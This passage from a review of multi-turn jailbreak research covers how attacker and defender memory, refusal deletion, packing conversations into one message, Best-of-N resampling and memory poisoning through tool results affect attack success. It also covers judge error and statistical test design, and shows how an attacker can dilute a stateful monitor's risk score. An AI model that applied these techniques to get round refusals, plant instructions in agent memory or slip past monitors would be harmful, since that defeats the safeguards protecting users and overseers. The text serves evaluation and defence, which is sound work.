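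The meeting result may arise because the attacker controls a segment of a meeting transcript, and a defender that keeps the session sees many versions of that segment, all pushing the same account number. Memory has less opportunity to help in the password scenario. Opus, as defender, leaked the password in all six battles with memory and all six without it. In the transcript described earlier, the leak came in the middle of a technical explanation, and a record of past requests may do little to prevent that kind of mistake.

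In the paper scenario, almost all the wins were against Gemini. With new-session instructions, Gemini lost five of six battles when fresh and four of six when persistent. With continuing-session instructions, it lost none when fresh and four when persistent, and this difference accounts for most of the increase in the bottom row of the first table.

So the 26-point benefit comes largely from one task, and three scenarios are too few to show how common such tasks are. Jain and colleagues also designed their benchmark around fresh sessions. Scenarios designed for one long conversation might give the attacker more to build on.

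### How much of the context an attack needs

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, started from successful multi-turn attacks, removed the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest k for which the attacker's last k messages alone get a judge's score of at least v − ε, where v is the original attack's score and ε is the drop that the experimenters allow. In one five-turn attack, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5 and the last two scored 5, so the horizon was two.

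They measured this for X-Teaming, in which several models plan and adapt an attack together, and for TROJail, a trained attacker. In attacks of three turns or more, 50 to 60% of the messages were enough on average. The largest set of five-turn attacks, 111 from X-Teaming, needed 51% of the messages, or between two and three. This is consistent with the finding by He and colleagues that their attacks often still worked after an earlier exchange was removed.

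The true horizon is probably somewhat longer. The target's replies vary from run to run, and each shortened version gets its own chance to succeed, so a lucky reply can make a short history look sufficient. The removed messages may also have helped the attacker find the later ones, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a replay can't show this.

Old context can also hinder the attacker. In a second experiment, attacks on 159 HarmBench requests continued for five more turns after failing in the first five. The table shows the average gain in success rate, in percentage points, across six target models.

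| Where the attack resumed | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the failed conversation | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| At its highest-scoring turn, with all earlier messages | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| At the same turn, with only the messages needed to reach that score | 17.4 | 19.2 |

Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.9% with the shortened history, but only to 22.0% when it continued from the full conversation. Finding the shortened history takes extra queries. ActorBreaker used 8.6 queries per request this way, against 6.1 with the full conversation, so part of its gain may come from extra attempts. That explanation is less likely for X-Teaming, which used slightly fewer queries in total (16.3 against 17.1).

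An attacker who has developed an attack over several turns can also pack it into one message, so the model doesn't need to remember earlier turns. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of red-teaming, notes that models without a conversation history are inherently more resistant to Crescendo, which is true when the attack is spread over several turns, as designed. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, converted the 537 human conversations in MHJ into single messages. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), drops the model's replies and lists the human's messages in order, as bullets, as numbered items or inside a short Python script. The model then has to answer them all in one reply.

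| Target | Original conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Python | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

Packing the conversation into one message with a single format raises success in six of the twelve results and lowers it in the other six, with changes ranging from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 14.3. Ha and colleagues emphasize the last column, where packing raises success by 3.6 to 17.5 points, but the packed version gets three attempts there and the original gets only one.

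The judging may also favor the packed version, because the judge scored the whole combined answer from M2S but only the last reply of each original conversation. But packed attacks drew replies with the maximum harm score less often in ten of the twelve comparisons. The packed attacks seem to work about as often as the originals but to produce somewhat less harmful answers.

A fresh session is therefore weak protection against an attack that somebody has already worked out, possibly because the model still answers the messages in order, so its later answers can follow from its earlier ones within the same reply. Some tactics need a real conversation, though. For example, telling the model to continue from its refusal seems to work less well when it hasn't refused anything yet.

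*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger dependence on history. Its method, STAR, softens the wording of the request, invents an expert persona who might plausibly make it, and continues for up to seven turns. Each prompt combines the persona, the history so far and the next request. If the target refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the history with a harmless substitute. On 50 HarmBench requests, STAR succeeded 74 to 96% of the time against five models, the newest being Gemini 2.0 Flash.

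They then removed one component at a time, using Llama 3 8B as the target and the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another standard collection. The full method succeeded on 94% of these. Removing the accumulated history caused the largest drop, 25.5 points, which would leave a success rate of about 68%. Removing the retry step lowered the rate by 19.7 points. Without that step, refusals stay in the history and the attacker loses up to three extra tries per turn, so the drop has two possible causes.

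In another test, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the final request fixed and edited the history before it. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier scenes, shortened each scene to 30 or 50% of its length, or kept only the last one or two. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation or in place of the first scene. Oddly, keeping the last two scenes reduced compliance more than keeping only the last one.

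This is compatible with the finding that attacks can do without half their messages, because the two experiments shorten the history differently. Wei and colleagues look for the shortest history that still works and let the target write new replies to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues make fixed cuts to a story whose scenes follow from one another, and such cuts can weaken an attack that would survive a well-chosen cut.

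The evidence on refusals is more consistent. *GRAF* (2025) presents a multi-turn attack based on the idea that refusals and safety warnings in the history make further refusals more likely. The attack discards refused exchanges and removes warnings from the replies it keeps. In the R³ experiments, the attacker also lost most of its advantage when the target could still see the failed turns. If a persistent session protects a model, the protection probably comes largely from the refusals in it.

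### Poisoned long-term memory

When a defender's memory persists across sessions, an attacker can try to plant an instruction or a false fact in it through a document or web page that the defender reads. This reverses the usual asymmetry, because the defender retains the planted content when the attacker may no longer be present.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) measured this for five memory systems that developers can add to an agent. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, works through a series of ordinary tasks in areas such as travel and banking, each in a new session. The memory system adds what it selects as relevant from earlier sessions. The experimenters insert the attacker's text into one tool result in the first session and do not intervene again. A run counts as affected if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session.

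| Memory system | Saved some of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs affected | Runs affected, optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

The first three columns of figures are for text that nobody had tuned to the memory system. For the last column, a second model rewrote the text using a description of the system and feedback from practice runs.

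Most of the systems saved the text almost every time, so the differences between them arise after storage. Graphiti, for instance, could store the text word for word and still leave it out of the facts it returned. After an agent follows a planted instruction, the memory system may also save a record of what the agent did, and later sessions can retrieve both the instruction and the record. Yang and colleagues suggest that this repetition makes the instruction look like an established requirement.

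A memory that already held about 48 harmless conversations weakened the attack. In runs that mixed the four kinds of task, the agent retrieved and acted on the planted text less often with all five systems. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and none of its runs were affected, but 45.2% of Memora's runs still were. A test that starts with an empty memory therefore probably overstates the risk for a long-standing user, and the tester should report what the memory contained at the start.

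*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that plant false memories about the user. Assistants saved them up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. That range excludes cases in which the memory was never retrieved, so it isn't comparable to the share of affected runs in the table. The closest equivalent from Yang and colleagues also counts only tasks in which the agent retrieved the attacker's text. The agent acted on it in 14 to 24% of those tasks when the text was plain and 29 to 64% when it was optimized.

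*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tests six classes of memory poisoning on two agents and reports an average success rate of 50.5%. Attacks succeeded more often on agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively, and existing prompt-injection defences only partly addressed the problem.

### What to specify

"The defender kept the conversation" leaves at least four choices open, and the experiments above suggest that each can change the score.

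One setting is whether refusals stay in the context. The application may keep them word for word, replace them with a short notice or drop them, and a classifier that blocks a request before the model answers may leave no trace of it in the conversation. The tester should handle refusals the same way the product does. For a model that many developers will build on, it makes sense to run the same attacks with refusals kept and with refusals removed, because the model's developer doesn't control which option a customer will choose.

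The report should also say whether the attacker can delete turns, how many times, and whether it can return to any earlier point or only undo the last message. A chat user who can't delete turns may still be able to open a new chat and paste in the useful parts.

In a long episode, the application may cut or summarize the context. The MHJ conversations average about 2,700 tokens, so even fifteen of them would fit in a current model's context window, but an agent that reads files and web pages can fill its window much sooner. If the application drops the oldest messages first, an attacker can remove an early refusal from the context by sending enough harmless text. If a model writes a summary instead, the tester should check whether the summary includes refused requests and whether the attacker's text can influence it. The report should give the length at which the application cuts or summarizes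 the context and the number of episodes that reached it.

Finally, the tester has to decide what to tell the attacker about the defender's memory. A true description is the natural default, because a real attacker can usually find out what the model remembers by asking about an earlier message. The description should be separate from advice on strategy. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the two changed together, so nobody can tell whether the attacker did badly because of what it believed or because of how it was told to attack. A tester could give every attacker a true description, try several strategies against each defender, and put equal effort into improving them on practice scenarios. The tester would then compare the highest score for each defender on new scenarios.

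## Separating memory from extra attempts and scoring errors

An attacker with fifteen tries will usually do better than one with a single try, even if it learns nothing. The judge could also mistake a harmless reply for a success on any of the fifteen tries. Both effects raise the attack success rate (ASR), so a tester has to estimate them before attributing any of the increase to memory.

### Repeated attempts without learning

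Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed at least once, even if no single attempt becomes more effective. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. With 90 attempts, it succeeds at least once about 60% of the time.

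The tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty, so putting their average p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an upper bound on the expected success rate. The curve flattens as p rises, so hard tasks lower the expected rate more than easy ones raise it (Jensen's inequality). For example, with 15 attempts at each of two tasks, the expected success rate is 79% if p is 10% for both. If p is 20% for one and zero for the other, the average p is still 10%, but the expected success rate is only 48%.

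The bound can be loose. The scripts that Song and colleagues repeated had a 26.6% success rate in one trial, which puts the bound for success within ten trials at 95%, but the measured rate was 77.9%.

### Success by round in *Adaptive Adversaries*

Jain and colleagues rescored their 945 battles as if each had ended earlier. The last column applies the formula to the overall success rate in round 1, when the attacker has no history.

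| Rounds allowed | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 945 battles | Most that independent attempts would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0.0%) | 0 (0.0%) | 3 (1.0%) | 3 (0.3%) | 0.3% |
| 3 | 12 (3.8%) | 7 (2.2%) | 16 (5.1%) | 35 (3.7%) | 0.9% |
| 5 | 13 (4.1%) | 12 (3.8%) | 23 (7.3%) | 48 (5.1%) | 1.6% |
| 10 | 23 (7.3%) | 21 (6.7%) | 41 (13.0%) | 85 (9.0%) | 3.1% |
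| 15 | 25 (7.9%) | 30 (9.5%) | 53 (16.8%) | 108 (11.4%) | 4.7% |

By round 15 the attackers had won 11.4% of battles, more than twice the 4.7% the formula predicts. But three wins are too few to estimate p precisely. The upper end of the 95% interval for 3 wins in 945 is 0.93%, and at that rate independent attempts could give 13.1% by round 15. The first and last rows therefore can't show that memory matters.

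The rows in between are more informative. With independent attempts, the success rate per round can only stay level or fall, because the easiest battles end first. Here it rose from 0.3% in round 1 to about 1.7% per round in rounds 2 and 3, then dropped to between 0.5% and 0.8%. If the attempts had been independent, at least a third of the 35 wins in the first three rounds, or about 12, should have come in round 1. Only three did, and a count that low would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times (binomial test, p ≈ 0.0007).

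The attacks became more effective after the first round, but the curve alone can't show that memory was the cause. An attacker that expects more rounds may use the first one to probe, and so open with a weaker message than the best one it could write. The history control is better evidence because it kept the number of attempts the same, and attackers without history won none of 36 battles.

### Best-of-N, an attack that only resamples

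*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies entirely on extra attempts. A program scrambles some letters of a harmful request, randomly changes the capitalization, adds typing noise and sends the result. It repeats this until a classifier flags a reply or the budget runs out, without using information from earlier attempts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when asked each one once in plain wording. Best-of-N succeeded on 41% with 100 attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. The researchers read every flagged reply, so these successes aren't just classifier errors.

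Best-of-N is a demanding baseline for attacks that have memory. With up to 100 queries, R³ succeeded on 27.8% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42.2% to GPT-4o, while Best-of-N reached 41% and 50%, respectively, with 100 attempts. The two studies used different selections of HarmBench requests and different judges, and Hughes and colleagues counted even incomplete answers as successes. Still, no one could conclude from these numbers that memory made the attacks more successful.

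With 500 attempts, randomly changing the text, as Best-of-N does, succeeded about 3.5 times as often as repeating the unchanged request against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 times as often against GPT-4o. This is a further reason to give a history-free attacker varied messages instead of letting it repeat itself.

Best-of-N also shows that a success rate can keep rising over thousands of attempts without learning. Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) with a power law, −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts, they forecast the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but explains that averaging over requests with very different success rates is enough to produce something close to one. The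 easy requests succeed within the first few attempts, while the hard ones succeed gradually over thousands.

### Mistakes by the judge

The same formula applies to scoring errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will record a false win in 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14% of fifteen-round episodes in which every reply was harmless. That is more than the entire 11.4% in the table above.

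False wins may be more common for some of the attackers being compared than for others, because an attacker that remembers the judge's feedback can learn what the judge wrongly counts as a win, as R³ may have done.

Fixed checks avoid random errors, but someone must still choose what they check. The main criterion used by Jain and colleagues mostly covers particular fields of the defender's output and excludes some text near a refusal. It gives 108 wins, while a broader criterion that searches the entire output for forbidden strings gives 152. Most of the extra wins come from two scenarios, and some are cases where the defender merely repeated a string the attacker had supplied. The narrower check also misses some real leaks. In one scenario, a word in the protected email address triggers its refusal filter.

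The choice of criterion changes which model looks safer. Opus lost 25 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 30 under the main criterion, but Opus lost 48 and GPT-5.4 lost 34 under the broader one. A third option is to keep the main criterion but exclude approvals of code that seemed to have been repaired, which leaves 97 wins in total.

The published success rates also changed. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues reported 8.3 to 19.0% across the three defenders, which corresponds to 121 wins, and the revised paper reports 7.9 to 16.8%, which is 13 fewer wins. The change is probably explained by 13 battles that stopped early on events the final criterion doesn't count. Nobody knows how those battles would have continued, so the revised paper gives a range of 108 to 121 wins.

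The results of the memory experiments in the same study hardly depend on the criterion. The broader search added no wins in the history control and one to the 58 wins in the defender-memory experiment. Differences between arms scored by the same judge seem more robust than the absolute scores.

Repeated sampling can make the score meaningless when the judge is crude. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording. With one reply per request, none of the three judging methods found a success. With 100 replies per request, the measured success rate was 100% using a search for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier, and 50% using a Qwen3 model with detailed scoring instructions. One author's informal reading gave about 42%. Some of the replies without a refusal were incoherent.

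### How often judges agree

*ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, measured judge reliability. A fine-tuned attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the same three models scored each of the 112 replies from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Claude and GPT-5.2 gave identical scores 60% of the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 52%, and Claude and Gemini 41%.

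These figures are less of a problem for counting successes, because most disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2, which both mean refusal. An attack counted as successful if its median score was at least 4, and the judges were unanimous on all four successes. But four successes are too few to show how the judges would score a large number of borderline replies. The study also can't settle whether models score their own replies differently.

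Three of the four successes came in the first round, when the attacker had nothing to remember, and the fourth came in the second. A multi-round score can therefore come almost entirely from first-round successes. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports the opposite pattern.

The attacker failed in two ways that a tester should watch for. It refused to write an attack three times, always against Gemini, and each refusal used up a round. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in the *ADVERSA* preprint, notes that these refusals make the target look more resistant than it is. In longer trial runs, the attacker also drifted from its goal and began to copy the target's polite tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". A long history can therefore hurt an attacker that was trained on single messages.

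### Replaying successful attacks

A tester can check whether a successful attack was luck by sending the same prompt again. Hughes and colleagues did this with prompts that had worked once in Best-of-N. At the same temperature, the prompts worked again only 15 to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so many of the original successes depended heavily on chance.

Jain and colleagues took the attacker's messages from 62 battles it had won and replayed each sequence unchanged, three times against each of the three defenders, so the attacker could no longer adapt. Every replay used a fresh session. The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the defender that had originally lost and in 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two.

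| Sequence first beat | Replayed against Opus | Replayed against GPT-5.4 | Replayed against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 16 of 36 (44%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 36 (3%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Gemini | 3 of 114 (3%) | 6 of 114 (5%) | 84 of 114 (74%) |

If the wins had been lucky draws from attacks that rarely work, the replays would have failed nearly every time. The attackers had evidently found messages that work fairly reliably on a particular defender. This is consistent with learning from the defender's replies but doesn't prove it, because a blind search that keeps only its successes would also find messages suited to the target.

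The replay also shows that a static attack set can understate a model's vulnerability. A tester who collected attacks that beat Gemini and ran them on GPT-5.4 would measure a 5% success rate, even though live attackers beat GPT-5.4 in 9.5% of battles across a much broader set of tasks. In the other direction, attacks that beat GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini as often as on GPT-5.4. Part of this asymmetry comes from the scenarios in which each defender happened to lose.

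### The same attacks with fixed budgets and judges

Zhang and colleagues measured how much budgets and judges distort comparisons between multi-turn attacks. They ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with the settings from the original papers and up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they limited every attack to five turns, three retries per turn and ten exchanges, with no restarts. They scored both sets of runs with the attack's own judge, and again requiring all three judges to agree.

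These are the results on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Fixed budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Fixed budget, all three judges | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 1st to 3rd |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 2nd to 2nd |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 3rd to 5th |
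| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 4th to 1st |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 5th to 4th |

Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of these attacks, rises from fourth place to first. On GPT-5 it rises from last to second, with 18.3% to X-Teaming's 25.2%. ActorBreaker depends most on its budget, because it normally restarts with a new conversational theme when it fails. Foot-in-the-Door loses 7.5 points under the smaller budget but 69.2 under the stricter judging.

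The controlled scores are imperfect too. Requiring three judges to agree will miss some real successes, and the judges may make the same mistakes because all three are GPT-4o with different instructions. Also, when Foot-in-the-Door's own lenient judge wrongly declares a success, the attack presumably stops early, and some of its remaining tries might have produced a success that all three judges would accept. Crescendo scored 5 points higher with a smaller budget, which is probably noise and gives some idea of how much these scores vary between runs.

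Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal with two simpler attacks on Vicuna. An attack that rewrote a request using up to 25 replies from the target succeeded 64% of the time, while a single attempt with DeepInception, a nested-story template, succeeded 32% of the time. When each attack was limited to five replies, the success rate of rewriting fell to 16% and that of DeepInception rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

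Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming's prompt generator, which works through a list of different strategies, with Crescendo's, which repeats one strategy with random variation. After 15 runs, the two had similar success rates. Random variation seems to have provided much of the benefit that an explicit record of strategies would.

### What ASR@k can mean

ASR@k can mean success within k linked rounds or over k independent runs, and extra tries affect the two differently. One run of R³ succeeded against GPT-4o 24.4% of the time, so five independent runs would have reached about 75% if every request were equally hard. They reached 42.2% because the attack failed on many requests in every run. Linked rounds aren't limited in this way, since an attacker that learns can become more likely to succeed in later rounds.

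Other papers define the score differently. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a prompt has to keep passing across k evaluations, so the score falls as k rises. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the share of replies that break the rules, much like Gray Swan's per-attempt rates, so extra attempts don't automatically raise the score. It also reports that share for unmodified requests.

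In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two survival rates measure different things.

A tester with stored results from independent attempts can calculate the score for any smaller k without running more tests. If s of M attempts at a task succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one success is

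1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 30 attempts, the score for k = 15 is 76%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this calculation and warns that it only describes an attacker with k tries if the attempts really differ. As a check, the paper recommends counting the distinct replies. The formula doesn't work for linked rounds, where the order matters.

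### A worked test plan

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an attacker's memory raises the ASR against a chat model that starts a new session each round. The plan needs three arms, each with the same attacker model, tasks and defender:

| Arm | What the attacker has | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The goal | The plain request, 15 times |
| Vary | The goal and a list of 15 approaches written in advance | A new message each round, using a different approach |
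| Remember | The goal, the same list, and all earlier messages and replies | A new message each round |

The difference between the repeating and varying arms shows what the attacker gains from diverse messages. The difference between the varying and remembering arms is the main result, and the tester should state this before starting. Both of those arms get the list of approaches, because otherwise the list would act as a memory that only one attacker had.

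Every episode gets exactly 15 queries to the defender, including any that the attacker later discards. If the attacker refuses to write a message, the program records the refusal and asks again, up to three times. If there is still no message, the round stays empty, and the tester reports the number of empty rounds in each arm. The attacker with history will use more tokens because it reads a growing transcript, so the report should include token counts too.

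The simplest stopping rule is to run all 15 rounds in every episode and find the first success afterward. This prevents a false positive from cutting an episode short, and it lets the tester rescore the complete data with a second judge. It adds few rounds when most attacks fail. The 945 battles in *Adaptive Adversaries* stopped at the first success and still used 93% of their possible rounds.

**Blinded judging.** The tester mixes the replies from all arms and shows the judge only the goal, the attacker's message and the reply, without the arm or round number. The attacker never sees the judge's verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the scorer that picks the best reply from the judge that decides whether it succeeded. If the attack needs both, the tester should use a separate model for each. People who don't know which arm a reply came from then check every reply the judge flagged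 as successful, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

The tester should also run the judge on replies known to be harmless. If the judge flags none of 300 such replies, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%, which would mean false wins in up to 14% of episodes. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies, so having people check the flagged replies is usually a better use of effort.

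**Sample size.** If the tester expects 30% with memory and 15% without, the usual approximation for the number of episodes per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires about 134 episodes per arm. Judge errors also raise the number required. If an unchecked judge awarded false wins in 14% of otherwise failed episodes, the two rates would become about 40% and 27%, and the tester would need about 206 episodes per arm.

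Forty tasks with three episodes each give 120 episodes per arm, or 360 episodes and 5,400 defender queries in total. Episodes on the same task tend to have similar results, so the analysis should compare the arms within each task, and adding tasks is better than adding repeats. A result of 36 wins against 18 would put the effect of memory at 15 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 25. That would show that memory helps this attacker but leave the size of the benefit quite uncertain.

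### What to report

A published result should include:

- whether the ASR is a share of episodes, runs, messages or replies, and exactly what k counts;
- the number of successes after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 rounds, and the median number of queries before the first success;
- what the attacker and the defender each kept between rounds, and when the tester erased it;
- the queries used in each arm, including deleted turns, restarts and any practice before the test;
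- attacker refusals, technical failures and how the tester counted them;
- the stopping rule, and whether the attacker saw any scores;
- the judge's version and instructions, what it could read, its error rates on replies labelled by people, and the result under at least one other reasonable criterion;
- the score for the unmodified request with the same number of attempts;
- the number of tasks, the number of episodes per task, and an interval for every main comparison;
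- the model versions, system prompts, temperatures and test dates;
- the share of the attacker's messages, and of the defender's replies, that were distinct.

The tester should also publish the full record of each episode if it is safe, or share it with other researchers on request. Much of the reanalysis of *Adaptive Adversaries* is possible only because its transcripts and counts are public.

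## Testing defences that track one conversation

A filter that judges one message at a time can approve every step of an attack like Crescendo, because no single step looks harmful. A conversation monitor keeps a running record of the dialogue and judges where it is heading. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA), the failure such a monitor should catch. CRA occurs when the conversation as a whole breaks the rules and every turn scores below the filter's limit, but a score that also uses the earlier turns would cross its own limit.

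In the notation used so far, the monitor's record M is one part of the defender's record D. After each turn the monitor computes

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ, yₜ)

and raises an alarm if a risk score r(Mₜ) reaches a threshold θ. The designs below differ mainly in the update rule U.

### Reading the whole transcript

The simplest update adds the new message and reply to a transcript and has a model read all of it. GPT-4o-mini, used this way, perfectly separated attacks from harmless conversations in a synthetic test set from Mishra and colleagues. They consider the method too slow and expensive to deploy. At their estimate of $0.0003 per conversation, a million conversations would cost $300, so the stronger objections are the delay of one to three seconds and the need to send private transcripts to another company.

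A company can run smaller guard models on its own machines, which keeps the transcripts private, but their speed and quality vary. Llama Guard 3, with a billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.996 on the synthetic conversations and 0.695 on a set with human-written attacks. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The smaller Qwen3Guard takes about 1.2 seconds per conversation on an ordinary processor and had an AUROC of 0.997 on the human-written set. The paper also reports that when Qwen3Guard catches 90% of the attacks in that set, it flags every harmless conversation, which is incompatible with that AUROC. Tied scores may be the cause.

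### Adding up risk

Mishra and colleagues propose a monitor that reduces each turn to three signals:

- S₁ is drift, one minus the cosine similarity between the opening request and a summary of the conversation so far.
- S₂ measures how complete a profile the replies have given of each person or organization. Each disclosed fact adds 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.35 to that profile's weight, depending on how sensitive it is.
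- S₃ is the rate at which refusals are declining over the last few turns.

The score is 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃), where σ is the logistic function and κ sets how sharply it responds to S₃. The suggested warning level is 0.45.

Suppose a user asks a company's assistant about one employee, and the company tracks four facts per person, one at each level of sensitivity. The largest possible weight is then 0.70. With a single person, S₂ is the weight so far multiplied by the square of the share of facts disclosed, then divided by 0.70. The assistant never refuses, so S₃ is 0 and σ(0) = 0.5, which adds 0.10 to every score. The drift values in this example are made up.

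| Turn | The reply discloses | Weight so far | Share of facts | S₂ | S₁/2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 0.05 | 1/4 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Job role | 0.15 | 2/4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Weekly schedule | 0.35 | 3/4 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Home address | 0.70 | 4/4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

In turn 4 the score is 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.62, and the alarm sounds. But the reply that triggers it contains the home address, so the alarm helps only if the application holds each reply until the monitor has scored it. The paper sets a separate warning level of 0.20 for S₂ alone, which would have triggered a warning one turn earlier.

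The attacker can also dilute the score. If it asks where a second employee works before requesting the address, the largest possible weight doubles to 1.40, S₂ ends at 0.50 instead of 1.00, and the final score is 0.40, below the warning level. Mishra and colleagues state that S₂ can't fall while disclosures accumulate, but that is true only if the list of people is fixed in advance.

The weighted sum also performs badly on their own data. They generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each, half attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics, and then made a paraphrased version of the set. Because of the weighted sum's poor performance, they recommend a learned replacement, CRA-Net. Like hierarchical encoders for long dialogues, it works on two levels. The lower level condenses each turn into eight numbers, and a small recurrent network processes the sequence of turns.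 A variant, CRA-Net DA, is trained so that its internal state doesn't reveal the type of attack. The false-alarm rates below are for thresholds chosen to catch 90% of attacks in a validation set.

| Monitor | AUROC, original wording | False alarms | AUROC, paraphrased | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
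| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

CRA-Net had evidently learned the phrasing of the templates. It also did poorly on types of attack missing from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained it without attacks that assemble a personal profile, its AUROC on those attacks was 0.000, meaning that every harmless conversation scored higher than every attack. The harmless conversations were about public figures such as Marie Curie, whose names the software recognized more readily than the invented names in the attacks.

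On the original wording, CRA-Net's first alarm came with 1.8 turns of the eight left on average, and CRA-Net DA's with 3.7 left. (Elsewhere the paper defines time to detection relative to the start of the attack, so these averages need some caution.)

The thresholds transfer poorly from synthetic to human-written data. CRA-Net DA had an AUROC of 0.929 on the human-written set, which suggests that it learned something general. But plain CRA-Net, using the threshold set on synthetic data, caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%.

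The paper's main result is that CRA-Net DA catches every synthetic attack with at most 1% false alarms. Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold, 0.492, on the same 1,000 ordinary conversations they used to measure false alarms. At a threshold of 0.476, the monitor flagged all 1,000. Because the two thresholds differ by only 0.016, the false alarm rate could easily be much higher on a new sample of conversations. The paper also lists 90% detection at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, although raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. The 90% may be the target rather than a measurement.

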